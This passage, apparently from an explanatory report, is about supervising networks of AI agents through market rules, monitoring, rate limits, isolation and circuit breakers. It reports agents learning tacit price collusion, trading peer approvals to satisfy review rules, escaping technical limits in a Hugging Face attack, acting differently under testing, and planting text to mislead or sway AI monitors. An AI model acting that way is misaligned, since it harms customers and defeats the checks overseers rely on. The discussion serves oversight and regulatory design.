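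*Artificial Institutions* (2026) found that changing only the rules of the simulated market altered results about as much as large differences between model families. A test could therefore be badly misleading if its auction rules are wrong, even if it uses the right agents.

*Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) lists four properties that a valid society of agents needs: members with their own objectives, shared rules, the freedom to decide how to act, and a large population that interacts over time. The paper concludes that no existing system has all four. The naming game, for instance, had small populations and gave every agent the same aim. The list is a useful checklist for a test market, but it excludes agents that meet on the open web without common rules, where a regulator has the least control.

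Agents may also behave better if they recognise a test, as developers have sometimes seen their models do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* warns that failures between agents often emerge unexpectedly and are hard to demonstrate in a laboratory. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) acknowledges considerable uncertainty about how agents will interact at scale.

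A simulation is therefore better at showing that a harm can happen than at showing that it will not. Regulators can test a simulation by comparing its predictions with what real agents do. If simulated buyers nearly always take the first offer, for example, the marketplace's operator can check its records to see whether real customers' agents do the same. A simulation that gets several such patterns right deserves more trust, but its predictions about a crisis that has never occurred still deserve less trust than its predictions about ordinary trading.

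### Indicators for a live network

Once agents are in use, a supervisor can track how much they depend on the same suppliers. Competition authorities measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, the sum of suppliers' squared market shares. Ten agent vendors with equal shares give an index of 0.1, but if all ten build on the same model, the index for models is 1, the highest possible value. A supervisor should calculate the index for models, tools and data sources as well as for vendors.

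Similar behaviour can reveal undeclared connections between agents. Suppose two agents each buy from a certain seller on 10% of days. If they choose independently, both should buy from that seller on the same day about 1% of the time. If the records show 6%, something probably connects their choices, although it may only be a discount that attracted both.

Message counts are most informative when compared with the work that agents complete. If messages per sale rise tenfold, the agents may be stuck haggling or may have found a new use for the channel. Where agents are supposed to work alone, as in the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack, even one message between them should raise an alarm.

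An analyst can look for coordination by comparing the real records with copies in which the times of each agent's actions have been shuffled. If prices follow each other far more closely in the real records, the pattern is unlikely to be due to chance. The analyst still has to allow for shared causes, such as a rise in the wholesale price.

Magistrali and Shani offer a way to measure how strongly agents follow one another before anyone attacks them. From twelve groups without attackers, they calculated how often an agent dismissed an alert after seeing between zero and five dismissals in its last five encounters. They then predicted what would happen if *k* of the 12 agents always chose to dismiss. If the others dismiss with probability *m*, the share of dismissals that an agent encounters is roughly

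((12 − *k*) × *m* + *k*) ÷ 12

The forecast is the value of *m* at which the agents' usual response to that share produces *m* again. With four attackers, the forecast was 65.4%, at which agents would encounter dismissals about 77% of the time. The measured value of *m* was 65.8%. Forecasts for two and five attackers were also within one percentage point of the measured values.

This is promising, but forecasts counted as successful if they came within five points, and always guessing 65% would have met that standard too. In groups of 24 and 48, the forecasts also met it but tended to be slightly high. The researchers could not test the method properly on three other model families, because those models gave nearly the same answer whatever their peers did.

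### Warning signs of abrupt change

Some systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a sudden change. May's model of a large system shows this slowing. In the earlier example, where the limit was 250 parts, the slowest disturbance in a system of 100 parts takes about three times as long to fade as it would in an isolated part. With 200 parts it takes about nine times as long, and with 240 about 50 times.

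A supervisor can look for this slowing without knowing where the limit is. When disturbances fade more slowly, each reading resembles the one before it more closely, and the fluctuations grow. In the simplest case, if a fraction *a* of every disturbance remains at the next reading, the variance (a measure of the fluctuations' size) is proportional to 1 ÷ (1 − *a*²), so it roughly quadruples when *a* rises from 0.5 to 0.9. In 2009 the ecologist Marten Scheffer and colleagues reviewed evidence for such signs in ecosystems, the climate and financial markets.

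False alarms are a serious problem because sudden changes are rare. Suppose a monitor checks a marketplace every hour, or 8,760 times a year, and wrongly raises an alarm in 1% of checks, which is about 88 false alarms a year. If four crises occur and the monitor catches three, only about 3% of its alarms are genuine, and staff will soon ignore them.

If the two measures' errors were independent, requiring both to give a warning at once would cut false alarms to about one a year, but it would also reduce the share of crises caught from 75% to 56%. The errors are unlikely to be independent, since a holiday sale can make prices and message volumes fluctuate together. Such alarms are better suited to prompting a closer look than to shutting down a market.

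Many failures give no such warning. Agents that discover an open channel can change their behaviour within an hour, without a gradual loss of stability. In Magistrali and Shani's fitted model, the group had only one stable state, and attackers shifted its average behaviour without pushing it over a tipping point. A supervisor watching only for slower recovery could miss such an attack.

### Supervisors that use AI agents

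No human team could read all the traffic in a large agent network, so some researchers want regulators to have their own agents. *The Agentic Regulator* (Kurshan, Balch and Byrd, 2025) proposes four layers of oversight for finance. Small programs beside each AI model would block forbidden actions within milliseconds, and each firm would monitor its own systems. The regulator's agents would search anonymised data from many firms for signs of collusion or instability, and independent auditors would check the rest.

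The regulator's agents could see patterns that no single firm can, such as several banks' agents selling the same asset together. But they might share the weaknesses of the agents they watch. Kurshan and colleagues warn that finance relies on a few outside models, and recommend varied components so that one flaw does not disable the whole system.

Adding monitors helps less when they share a weakness. Suppose that each monitor misses 10% of incidents. Two monitors with independent errors would both miss only 1%. If both use the same model, which cannot recognise 5% of incidents, and their other errors are independent, they would both miss about 5.3%. Even a hundred such monitors would all miss 5%. Adding one monitor built on a different model, or a simple program that counts messages, may therefore help more than adding many copies of the same monitor.

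Monitors that are themselves AI agents can influence one another, like any other population of agents. The agents that Magistrali and Shani tested were acting as security monitors, and their verdicts changed when they could see each other's. In one experiment, three of the 12 agents were attackers, and the rate at which the honest monitors dismissed an alert rose by 21 percentage points. It did not rise when the monitors could also read each other's reasons. For another alert, however, reading reasons made the monitors dismiss it more often even without an attack. A supervisor would do better to have each monitor record its verdict before it sees any others.

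The supervised agents can plant text that misleads a monitor. A monitor that can only read data and alert a human gives them less to exploit than one that can freeze accounts. Supervisors can estimate what their monitors miss by regularly adding invented incidents to the data, including some that earlier monitors failed to catch.

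## Setting rules for the environments agents share

A marketplace operator can use monitoring to detect that sellers' agents have settled on high prices, but monitoring alone does not bring prices down. The operator could ask every deployer to change its agent, or it could change the marketplace, for instance by ranking listings differently, and let the agents adapt.

A marketplace rule applies to every agent that trades there, including agents that join later with untested models. The operator does not have to see anyone's instructions or work out which agent was at fault, which is useful when none of them was. But the rule has no effect outside the marketplace, and whoever writes it gains a gatekeeper's power over everyone who trades there.

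### Seven kinds of rule

*Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (Ghoroghi, 2026) uses an old distinction from research on multi-agent systems between making violations impossible and detecting and punishing them. In a block of flats where agents control the heating, a program could check the agents' commands to the boiler and block dangerous ones. A fine for the same commands would work only on agents whose owners care about the money. A rule that exists only in an agent's instructions takes almost no effort to write, but it neither prevents nor punishes violations.

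The table applies these ideas to the marketplace where the man bought his washing machine.

| Rule | What it changes for an agent | How people or agents get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Entry conditions | The agent needs an identifier or a deposit to trade, so exclusion costs its owner something | Enter with a well-behaved agent and replace its model later |
| Permissions | The software refuses certain actions, so trying them gains nothing | Ask an agent that has the permission to do it |
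| Quotas | Each action uses up a limited allowance, so pointless ones become wasteful | Spread the activity over many accounts |
| Fees | An action has to be worth more than it costs | Pay, if the owner is rich, or move the activity somewhere free |
| Approval rules | A change needs another agent's consent | Trade approvals, or approve without looking |
| Sanctions | Breaking a rule has an expected cost | Stay just below the limit, or abandon the punished account |
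| Appeals | A wrongly punished agent can recover, so honest owners have less reason to leave | File appeals in bulk to delay every penalty |

Quotas and sanctions work only if agents have reliable identifiers, since both fail when an owner can simply open another account.

### How prices rise without an agreement

Suppose two sellers' agents offer the same washing machine, which costs each seller £400, and ten customers a day buy one. If both agents charge £500, they split the customers equally and each seller earns 5 × £100 = £500 a day. If one agent cuts its price to £480, it wins nine of the ten customers and its seller earns 9 × £80 = £720. The cut is profitable as long as the rival doesn't react, and this is how competition normally pushes prices down.

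Suppose the rival's agent responds the next day by dropping to £420. The first agent matches it, and both stay at that price for three days before returning to £500. Each seller earns only 5 × £20 = £100 on each of those days. The original cut brought the first seller an extra £220, but the three days of low prices cost it £1,200. After this has happened a few times, both agents have good reason to leave their prices alone, although neither has sent the other a message.

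Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues showed in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020) that simple pricing programs can learn to collude. Each program kept a table of estimates of the long-run profit from each possible price, given the prices in the previous round. It usually chose the price with the highest estimate but sometimes tried another at random, less often as time went on, and updated the table after each round. Nobody told the programs to cooperate, yet they earned 70% to 90% of the extra profit that a monopolist would make over normal competition. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both then raised their prices again over several rounds.

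The pricing programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to arrive at high prices. At one price a day, 300,000 rounds would take more than 800 years. A firm could train its program in a simulation first, but the program would then face rivals it had never practised against. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) also cites research suggesting that some apparent collusion comes from programs that explore too little, rather than from sophisticated coordination. Buyers pay the same either way, but the remedy depends on the cause. Better training is needed when a program hasn't discovered lower prices, but if it has learned to retaliate, the market has to be one in which retaliation doesn't work.

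The German petrol stations are the best evidence from a real market. Assad, Clark and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), did not know which stations had bought pricing software, so they inferred it from abrupt changes in how a station set its prices, such as a much faster response to competitors. Margins did not rise at stations without a local competitor, which suggests that the software did not raise margins elsewhere just by judging better what drivers would pay. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both had adopted the software. In the 2020 version of the study, the rise began about a year after both had done so. The delay could reflect either gradual learning by the software or a vendor adjusting its product, and outsiders cannot tell which.

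Language-model agents need far less practice to keep prices high, presumably because their training text already covers price wars. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) put GPT-4 agents into a market much like Calvano's. Within 300 rounds the agents were charging well above the competitive price, and their written plans mentioned avoiding price wars. Prices were lower, though still above the competitive level, when the instructions included a reminder that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. A deployer could therefore raise or lower prices with a sentence in the instructions that a lawyer would probably overlook.

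Agents can also divide up a market. In a 2024 experiment by Lin and others, which Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues later built on, two agents each ran a firm that could make two products, and each firm had lower costs for one of them. Each agent soon specialised in its cheaper product and nearly monopolised it. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also cite work by Affonso (2026) in which a platform and its sellers separately learn to exploit the biases of customers' shopping agents. Looking only for similar prices among sellers would miss both patterns.

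### Why antitrust law struggles

In the United States, the main law against price-fixing is section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. A firm that sets its price by watching a rival has not agreed to anything, and courts have long treated such parallel conduct as lawful on its own. A plaintiff also needs evidence of an agreement, such as proof of a meeting, but two agents that learned from each other's prices will not have met.

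There is a serious argument for requiring an agreement. Donald Turner, a law professor who later ran the US Justice Department's antitrust division, pointed out in 1962 that a court could hardly order a firm to ignore how its rivals will react, because no sensible manager could obey. This is less of a problem with software. In 2018 the economist Joseph Harrington proposed banning certain kinds of pricing programs, which investigators could identify by reading their code or observing how they respond to invented data.

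An investigator can learn little from a language-model agent's code, but could show the agent a rival's price cut and record its response. Firms in a healthy market also match their competitors' cuts, so the investigator would have to continue the test long enough to see whether both prices then rise back together.

California's AB 325, in force since 1 January 2026, amends the state's main antitrust statute to restrict "common pricing algorithms". These are any methods, including software, that two or more people use and that draw on competitors' data to influence prices or other commercial terms. The law forbids using or distributing such an algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade. It also forbids anyone who uses or distributes one to coerce others into adopting the prices it recommends. The law makes lawsuits easier to start, because plaintiffs must still allege facts that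 make an agreement plausible but no longer need to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action.

AB 325 fits cases like the Justice Department's 2024 case against RealPage, whose software used competing landlords' confidential data to recommend rents to them. It is less useful against agents that learn separately. If two washing machine sellers use different pricing agents, they have no common algorithm. If both agents run on the same language model, a court might treat the model as a common algorithm, but the plaintiff would still have to show an agreement or coercion. The German petrol stations could probably have behaved as they did without breaking AB 325.

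Since November 2023, Germany's competition authority has been able to investigate a whole sector and, if it finds a significant and lasting disruption of competition, order changes without proving that anyone broke the law. This suits tacit collusion much better than having to prove a violation, because the authority can treat high prices as a fault in the market. But it also imposes costs on firms that did nothing illegal, and the authority needs strong evidence that its remedy will help.

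### Redesigning the market

A marketplace can change how it ranks sellers without proving anything in court. Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2023), in *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms*, simulated platforms that gave cheaper sellers a more prominent place. Learning programs could weaken a simple version of the rule by taking turns at the top. In a version that worked better, a seller that won the top place with a low price kept an advantage in later rounds as long as its price stayed low.

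In the washing machine example, the seller who cut to £480 would keep most of the customers even after its rival matched the price, so retaliation would be much less effective. Sellers could try to get around the rule by moving part of the price into delivery charges, so the ranking would have to use the total a customer pays. The rule also deliberately treats sellers unequally, so it needs outside scrutiny if the platform sells its own machines.

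Limiting how often agents may change their prices would slow programs that learn by trial and error, like those in Calvano's experiment. It would do less against language-model agents, which need only a few hundred rounds, or against programs that a vendor has already trained.

Publishing more information can make collusion easier. In 1993 Denmark's competition authority began publishing the prices that individual firms charged for ready-mixed concrete, so that buyers could find cheaper suppliers. Prices rose by 15% to 20% within a year, probably because each firm could see when another undercut it. German petrol stations have had to report price changes to a central database since 2013, which gives competitors' pricing programs the same data as drivers' apps. A marketplace could show current prices to customers and only delayed averages to sellers, but a seller could still get current prices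 by having an agent pose as a customer.

### Written bans and enforced penalties

The easiest remedy would be to tell agents not to collude. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested this in the kind of market Lin used. Each round, two agents each chose how much of two products to make, and each product's price fell as their combined output of it rose.

With Lin's demand and costs, each firm earns about 1,444 a round if both compete normally. If each firm leaves one product to the other, it earns 1,800 and customers pay about 11% more. Dividing the market therefore earns each firm about 356 more a round.

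The researchers compared three sets of rules, with 90 runs of each. Under the first, the agents were free to maximise profit. Under the second, their instructions banned collusion and market division. Under the third, a separate program compared the firms' published output with fixed limits and imposed penalties from a published list. Penalties began with a warning and rose to fines of 35%, 75% and 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200, and then to a temporary suspension. Two rounds of improvement earned a firm a credit that reduced a fine.

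Such a penalty deters a firm that cares only about profit if

probability of punishment × size of penalty ≥ extra profit from colluding

In the example, a 35% fine on 1,800 comes to 630. It outweighs the 356 only if the firm expects to pay it in at least 56% of the rounds in which it colludes. With a 75% fine, that threshold falls to 26%. An operator can thus make up for weak detection with heavier fines, though firms it fines by mistake also lose more.

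Severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs without rules, 44% with the written ban and 5.6% with enforced penalties. The written ban may have increased collusion when GPT-5 Mini ran both firms. In that case, the average collusion score rose from 2.93 to 3.60 on a scale from 0 to 4, but this comparison used only 15 runs for each set of rules. The enforced penalties reduced the average score in all six combinations of models.

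They did not make the agents compete willingly. The program had to step in at least once in 81 of the 90 runs and imposed 427 fines in total. Because it was ordinary code with fixed limits, an agent could not persuade it to make an exception.

Two features of the experiment make the size of the effect uncertain. The program punished high concentration and specialisation, and the researchers used the same two measures to score collusion, so agents that had found another way to keep prices high could have looked competitive. The agents' profits fell by about 16%, but part of that was the fines. Agents under enforcement also received an updated notice every round with their current status and the possible penalties, whereas the written ban never changed, so the reminders may explain some of the improvement. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that a two-firm market leaves out a lot,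 including contracts and new competitors, and that agents could learn to game fixed limits.

### Approvals that agents traded

Hugging Face's nine-day software project of November 2026, run by AI agents that exchanged about 175,000 messages, offers a less controlled comparison. Software enforced a limit on what the agents could access, and the limit held. Another rule required an agent to get a peer's approval, and agents satisfied it by trading approvals.

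The result makes sense given what each rule required. The access limit did not depend on any agent's cooperation. The approval rule required only that an approval exist, and agents can produce one fastest by swapping approvals. A careful review takes time and brings the reviewer no benefit, while refusing approval may lead the other agent to refuse the reviewer's own requests later.

Assigning reviewers at random would make it harder for two agents to privately trade approvals. In a project with 50 agents, the chance that an agent is assigned to review its own reviewer's work is about 2%. Random assignment would not help if all the agents habitually approved everything. To prevent that, the operator has to check the reviewers, for example by occasionally submitting faulty changes and suspending the approval rights of agents that let them through.

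Rules can also require reviewers to do work that leaves a record. The Russian-language article *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026) describes a 12-week experiment in which nearly a thousand agents from 35 laboratories produced 936 studies and founded a journal. The journal's reviewers, also agents, examined the code attached to papers and reran the experiments on the original data, which exposed errors that were not visible in the text. The case shows that agents can review in this way. It does not show that they would do so reliably, because the article does not report how often reviewers skipped the work, and people had set the agents' general directions and budgets.

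Many products mix rules that software enforces with rules that are only written instructions, and a regulator should find out which are which. Help Net Security's *DeepSeek open-sources Super-Agent, a coding agent that watches team chats for work* (2026) explains that the agent's host software enforces the list of who may request work, so a message or quoted document cannot widen the agent's permissions. However, a written prompt controls whether finished code joins the main project automatically, and the host adds no check of its own. People make that decision by default, but a team that wants to guarantee this would have to protect the project itself, for instance by refusing any change that a human has not signed.

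Technical limits are only as reliable as the software that enforces them, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July escaped from theirs. Where a mistake could do serious harm, an operator should assume that a technical limit may fail and back it up with penalties or human checks.

### Google DeepMind's bounded markets

Researchers at Google DeepMind want to build whole economies out of such rules. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) worry that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, may first appear as a network of less capable agents with complementary skills. There may be no clear moment when it arrives, and testing one model at a time could miss it.

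One proposal is for agents to trade with each other inside a sandbox, a market with controlled connections to the outside. Agents would get outside data only through approved gateways, and people would check consequential outputs before they took effect. Every agent would need an identifier tied to a legal owner and a registered role, such as data analyst, that determined what it could read and do. The market would also have fees, deposits and automatic halts. The proposal also includes safety standards for individual agents, continuous monitoring and outside regulation. The aim is to have different layers of protection that will not all fail at once.

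Agents would pay one of the fees for cluttering a shared database. The fee would be high for text that was 95% redundant with existing entries and low for new, verifiable information. In the washing machine case, repeating the word "quiet" in forty reviews would be expensive. But forty customers who had each heard for themselves that a machine was quiet would also pay, and a fee based on similarity alone would be low for an original lie. Tomašev and colleagues accept that redundancy is sometimes useful and that each setting would need its own way to estimate what information is worth.

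Under a deposit scheme, an agent would put down money before taking on a high-stakes task and lose it if an independent AI overseer found that it had acted maliciously or negligently. If cheating earns £50 and the overseer catches one case in ten, the deposit has to be at least £500 to deter it. A large company can tie up £500 for each of a thousand tasks more easily than a one-person business can for ten. Agents would also have a reason to mislead the overseer, since doing so could release their own deposits or make competitors lose theirs.

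Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses. Agents are economically valuable because they affect the outside world, but every connection that lets them do so also gives harm a way out. Human checkers may be overwhelmed or manipulated. Careful agents may cost more to run and lose business to careless ones unless buyers pay extra for a safety certificate. Whoever runs the market's central systems could abuse them or lose control of them.

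An earlier paper, *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), calls a fully sealed sandbox useless but says that any opening could let a crisis inside spread to the real economy. It suggests giving agents their own currency, which people could exchange for a budget of computing power or real-world actions. This would work as a quota, because an agent that had spent its budget could do nothing more outside the sandbox until somebody topped it up.

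Ghoroghi argues that recent frameworks for governing language-model agents, such as *Institutional AI*, are rebuilding older work on multi-agent systems while leaving out its hardest results, including proofs of what no set of rules can achieve. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite published one such proof in 1983. When only the buyer knows what a machine is worth to her and only the seller knows what it costs him, no trading rule can in general guarantee all at once that every worthwhile sale takes place, that nobody is forced to take part, and that the market needs no outside subsidy. Anyone who designs a market for agents has to give up at least one of these guarantees, and it is better to choose deliberately. The DeepMind proposal draws heavily on economics but doesn't make this choice either.

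A more practical objection is that deployers might not use an approved market. Those with the riskiest agents have the least reason to pay deposits and undergo inspections while they can still use the open web. A regulator can require licensed businesses such as banks to use an approved market, but not hobbyists who run agents at home.

The DeepMind proposal and *Institutional AI* also differ on secrecy. Tomašev and colleagues want to hide the conditions that trigger an intervention, because agents would otherwise learn to stop just short of meeting them. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues publish the whole rulebook, so that agents can see the penalties and outsiders can check whether the operator follows its own rules. A regulator could reasonably ask operators to publish the forbidden conduct, the penalties and the right of appeal, but to show the exact detection limits only to an independent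 auditor.

Appeals deserve more attention than either proposal gives them. Ghoroghi points out that a program that enforces rules can be wrong because of a faulty sensor or a mistake in its model. He wants such a program to report its uncertainty and the reasons for its decisions, and he wants those it blocks to be able to appeal and get a remedy. He still thinks an imperfect check is far better than none, as with courts.

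### California's limit on requests from agents

An institution that receives agents' messages can set rules without building a market. Under California's public records law, anyone can ask a public agency for documents, and the agency has to answer by a deadline. Agents can write these requests at almost no cost, but a clerk has to deal with each one. At a hearing reported by Citizen Portal, the vice mayor of Vacaville warned that floods of AI-generated requests could delay permits and other local services.

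SB 1159, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, excludes AI systems, robots and autonomous agents from making records requests in their own right. According to Sheppard's *California Government Access Law Amendments* (2026), a law firm summary, a person may still use AI to make requests as long as their volume and frequency are consistent with ordinary human participation. Agencies may use verification tools to check whether AI was involved. The bill also covers laws on open meetings, environmental review and coastal planning, among other areas, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1159*. LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026) records final votes of 74–0 in the Assembly and 37–0 in the Senate.

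The exclusion of agents will probably matter less than the limit on volume, because nearly every agent acts for somebody who can put their own name on the request. The limit could stop a flood of requests, but "ordinary human participation" is vague. A journalist investigating police misconduct may send the same request to hundreds of departments, as reporters did long before AI, and an official who would prefer not to answer could call that abnormal. A campaigner could also stay within the limit by spreading requests over fifty volunteers.

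Detection is also difficult. When a senator asked who would be accountable if a consulting firm or somebody overseas flooded a city with requests, the bill's author, Christopher Cabaldon, said the bill creates no new enforcement duty. It clarifies that public participation laws are for people and that agencies need not apply them to software. This keeps costs down for small towns, but it leaves each agency to decide which requests to refuse, using tools that may mistake a person's plain prose for a machine's.

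Two civil liberties groups, Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, opposed the bill. According to an analysis for a California State Assembly committee, they objected that it puts up barriers to participation without doing much about fraud. The committee's proposed amendments answered part of this complaint by expressly protecting people's right to use AI. Fraud is a real concern, since a California State Senate press release mentions fake emails sent in the names of actual residents. The bill's ban on knowingly using AI to make it appear that a person took part addresses such fraud more directly than a limit on volume does.

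A companion law, AB 1821, gives agencies ten business days instead of ten days to decide on a request, which is usually about 40% longer. The change excludes nobody, but everyone has to wait longer. Agencies could also reduce the number of requests by putting frequently requested documents online, where an agent can collect them without using a clerk's time. If agencies limit requests by volume, they should publish the number they treat as normal and allow appeals.

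## Limiting speed, spread and simultaneous failure

A cap on how many requests one person can send works whatever the requests contain, so nobody has to foresee the abuse. Such limits are useful for agent networks, where the next failure may be one that no rule covers. They are meant to limit the damage from the first mistake, not to prevent it, so that a fault in one agent reaches ten others instead of ten thousand before anyone has read the alert.

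Rate limits slow agents down, and isolation restricts which other agents they can reach. A circuit breaker automatically slows or stops activity when a measured quantity passes a set limit. Using different models and suppliers makes it less likely that all the agents fail at once.

### When a fault spreads and when it dies out

Suppose that an agent picks up a fault, such as a planted instruction that it copies into its own messages. It contacts 20 other agents an hour and passes the fault on in 10% of those contacts. Its operator isolates it after two hours. By then it has caused

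20 × 0.1 × 2 = 4

new cases, and each of these causes four more. After five such rounds there are 1,024 new cases in the latest round alone. While healthy agents remain plentiful, the number of new cases doubles about every 21 minutes.

The fault dies out only if each case causes fewer than one other on average. With the other figures unchanged, the operator has to isolate faulty agents in under 30 minutes or hold contacts below five an hour. Smaller changes to both can also be enough. For example, with ten contacts an hour and isolation after 45 minutes, each case causes 0.75 others, and an outbreak that starts with one agent reaches an average of 1 ÷ (1 − 0.75) = 4 agents in total. The 30-minute limit runs from the moment an agent catches the fault, so if monitoring takes 25 minutes to detect it, staff have under five minutes to isolate the agent.

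Highly connected agents make this much harder. Suppose that 90% of agents have ten contacts an hour and 10% have 110. The average is still 20, but the busy agents account for 55% of all contacts, so they are also the likeliest to catch the fault. The average agent that catches it has

0.55 × 110 + 0.45 × 10 = 65

contacts an hour and causes 13 new cases instead of four. Operators would now have to isolate it within about nine minutes. Capping the busy agents at 20 contacts an hour would cut the 13 to about 2.4 without affecting the other 90%.

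These figures are invented, and it would be hard to measure how often real agents pass on a new kind of fault. But an operator can measure the two quantities it controls, which are contacts and the time it takes to isolate an agent.

### Rate limits

A common type of rate limit gives each agent an allowance that refills. A marketplace might allow a seller's agent one more message every 12 minutes and let it save up to five. An agent that has saved five can send them all at once, but over a long period it cannot average more than five an hour.

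The effect of a limit depends on what it counts. In 2002 Matthew Williamson, a researcher at Hewlett-Packard, proposed limiting how often a computer could contact machines it had not contacted recently. Ordinary computers mostly return to the same few machines, so a limit of one new machine a second hardly affected them, but the worst self-spreading programs of the time tried hundreds a second. A company's purchasing agent, which mostly deals with regular suppliers, could work under a similar limit.

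A limit on messages would probably have done little to stop the agents that attacked Hugging Face. They averaged about 58 messages and files each over nearly five days, and even agents active for only a fifth of that time would have averaged fewer than three an hour. But they posted on a shared board, where one message could reach hundreds of readers. The operator of such a board would have to limit how many agents can read each message, or delay new messages until a monitor has checked them. Like any quota, the limit should cover all of one principal's agents together.

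Deployers can also limit the speed of updates. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes. If it had sent the update to 1% of those computers and waited two hours, about 85,000 would have crashed. A deployer could introduce a new model to its agents in similar stages.

Delaying an update is dangerous when it fixes a security flaw. In *Agents of change*, a speech for the Bank of England, Sarah Breeden (2026) warns that attackers can study a published fix to find the flaw it repairs, then attack those who have not installed it. Releasing the fix to a small first batch, then to everyone else after a short wait, is a reasonable compromise.

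### Isolation

An operator can divide a network before anything goes wrong. If it splits 1,000 agents into 20 groups of 50 that exchange nothing, a fault that starts in one group reaches at most 50 agents. Most networks need some traffic between groups, though, and even a little can undo the division. Suppose a fault takes over a whole group, and each agent stays faulty for two hours and passes the fault on in 10% of its contacts. The group will pass the fault to fewer than one outside agent on average only if each member contacts other groups less than once every ten hours.

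A gateway between groups makes the division more practical. If it accepts only structured messages, such as a product number and a price, there is little room for a planted instruction. A gateway that cut the chance of passing on the fault from 10% to 0.1% would allow each agent almost ten outside contacts an hour. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which the G20 created after the 2008 crisis to watch for cross-border risks, recommended two measures of this kind in a June 2026 draft. Financial firms would separate their most valuable systems from the rest and, where appropriate, limit agents' contact with other agents until the firms were confident it was safe.

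Dividing agents into groups fails when the groups share something that nobody counted as a link, like the software store in OpenAI's tests. An operator should therefore list every folder, cache, login and tool that any two groups share before relying on isolation.

Isolating an agent after a fault appears means cancelling its credentials and blocking its connections. Waiting an hour for its identifier to expire, as in the earlier shopping agent example, would be too slow here because each case would cause two others in that time. The agent may also have started helper agents or passed on some of its permissions. Stephen T, an individual who responded to the FSB's draft, proposed that firms set a maximum time from the decision to full deactivation, test whether they can meet it, and make sure that the cancellation also takes effect downstream. Without such a test, a firm may discover during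 an emergency that switching off one agent has left its 30 helpers running.

Stopping agents abruptly can leave work half done, such as a flight booked without a hotel or a payment sent but not recorded. The DFSA's *Frontier and agentic AI* (2026), a discussion paper from Dubai's financial regulator, treats completing unfinished work and reconciling the results as part of recovery. Agents should keep a list of open commitments where their operator can read it after shutting them down.

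### Circuit breakers and the crash of May 2010

A circuit breaker needs a quantity to watch, a limit, an action to take when the limit is crossed, and a rule for restarting. Stock exchanges have used circuit breakers for decades, mostly to halt trading when prices fall too fast.

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share indices fell by 5% to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. An investment firm had set a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. Its target rate was 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency trading programs bought some of the contracts and rapidly resold them to each other. This raised the volume, so the firm's program sold faster. By 2:45 p.m. it had sold about 35,000 contracts, worth $1.9 billion, according to the official report quoted in Mother Jones (2010).

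At 2:45:28, software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) paused E-Mini trading for five seconds to prevent a cascade, in which each fall in price sets off automatic orders to sell. When trading resumed, prices stabilised and then rose. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the selling program carried on until 2:51, so the market recovered while it was still running. The pause may have worked by interrupting the interaction, without anyone having to identify or stop the program that started it.

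CME Group (2010) explained that the pause gave traders time to enter, change or cancel orders. The company had an interest in praising its own software, but slides from the stock-market regulator, the SEC (2010), also date the start of the rebound to the pause. Prices might have rebounded without the pause, and one crash is not enough evidence to tell.

The pause covered only one market. Buyers were also withdrawing from individual shares, and because no comparable pause applied to them, some traded for a penny over the next few minutes. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. Duffy (2010), CME's chairman, told the US Senate that month that rules needed to be consistent across markets. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee was satisfied with the pause but thought five seconds might be too short after major news.

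A five-second pause was long for trading programs that reacted in thousandths of a second. Many language-model agents take more than five seconds to complete one step, so such a pause might not affect them. A circuit breaker for these agents has to pause them long enough for new information to reach them or for a person to look at what they are doing.

### Knight Capital and checks at the source

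On 1 August 2012 an error at the trading firm Knight Capital turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes. The SEC found that Knight lost over $460 million. Knight's staff had installed new software on seven of eight servers, and the eighth still contained old code that sent orders without registering that they had already been filled. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which made matters worse.

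A market-wide halt would not have helped, because Knight was buying some shares and selling others, and the market as a whole was not collapsing. The error was easiest to catch inside the firm. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them. According to the SEC's press release, Knight also lacked a control to compare the orders leaving its router with those that had entered it. Knight made about 19,000 trades for every customer order, so even a crude comparison would have raised an alarm within seconds.

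American regulators already required such controls. The market access rule of 2010 requires a broker to block erroneous orders, duplicate orders and orders that would exceed credit and capital limits it has set in advance (WilmerHale, *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*). Knight paid a $12 million fine in the first case enforcing the rule (Seward & Kissel, *SEC Fines Knight Capital $12 Million*). The rule was sensible, but it could protect the market only after firms had built the controls and checked that they worked.

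The same approach suits AI agents because it does not depend on a central exchange. A simple program between the washing machine buyer's agent and his bank could block a second purchase or anything above £500, whatever the agent had read. This would cap the man's loss even though the program would not detect that forty reviews had misled the agent.

### Halts in 2015 and 2020

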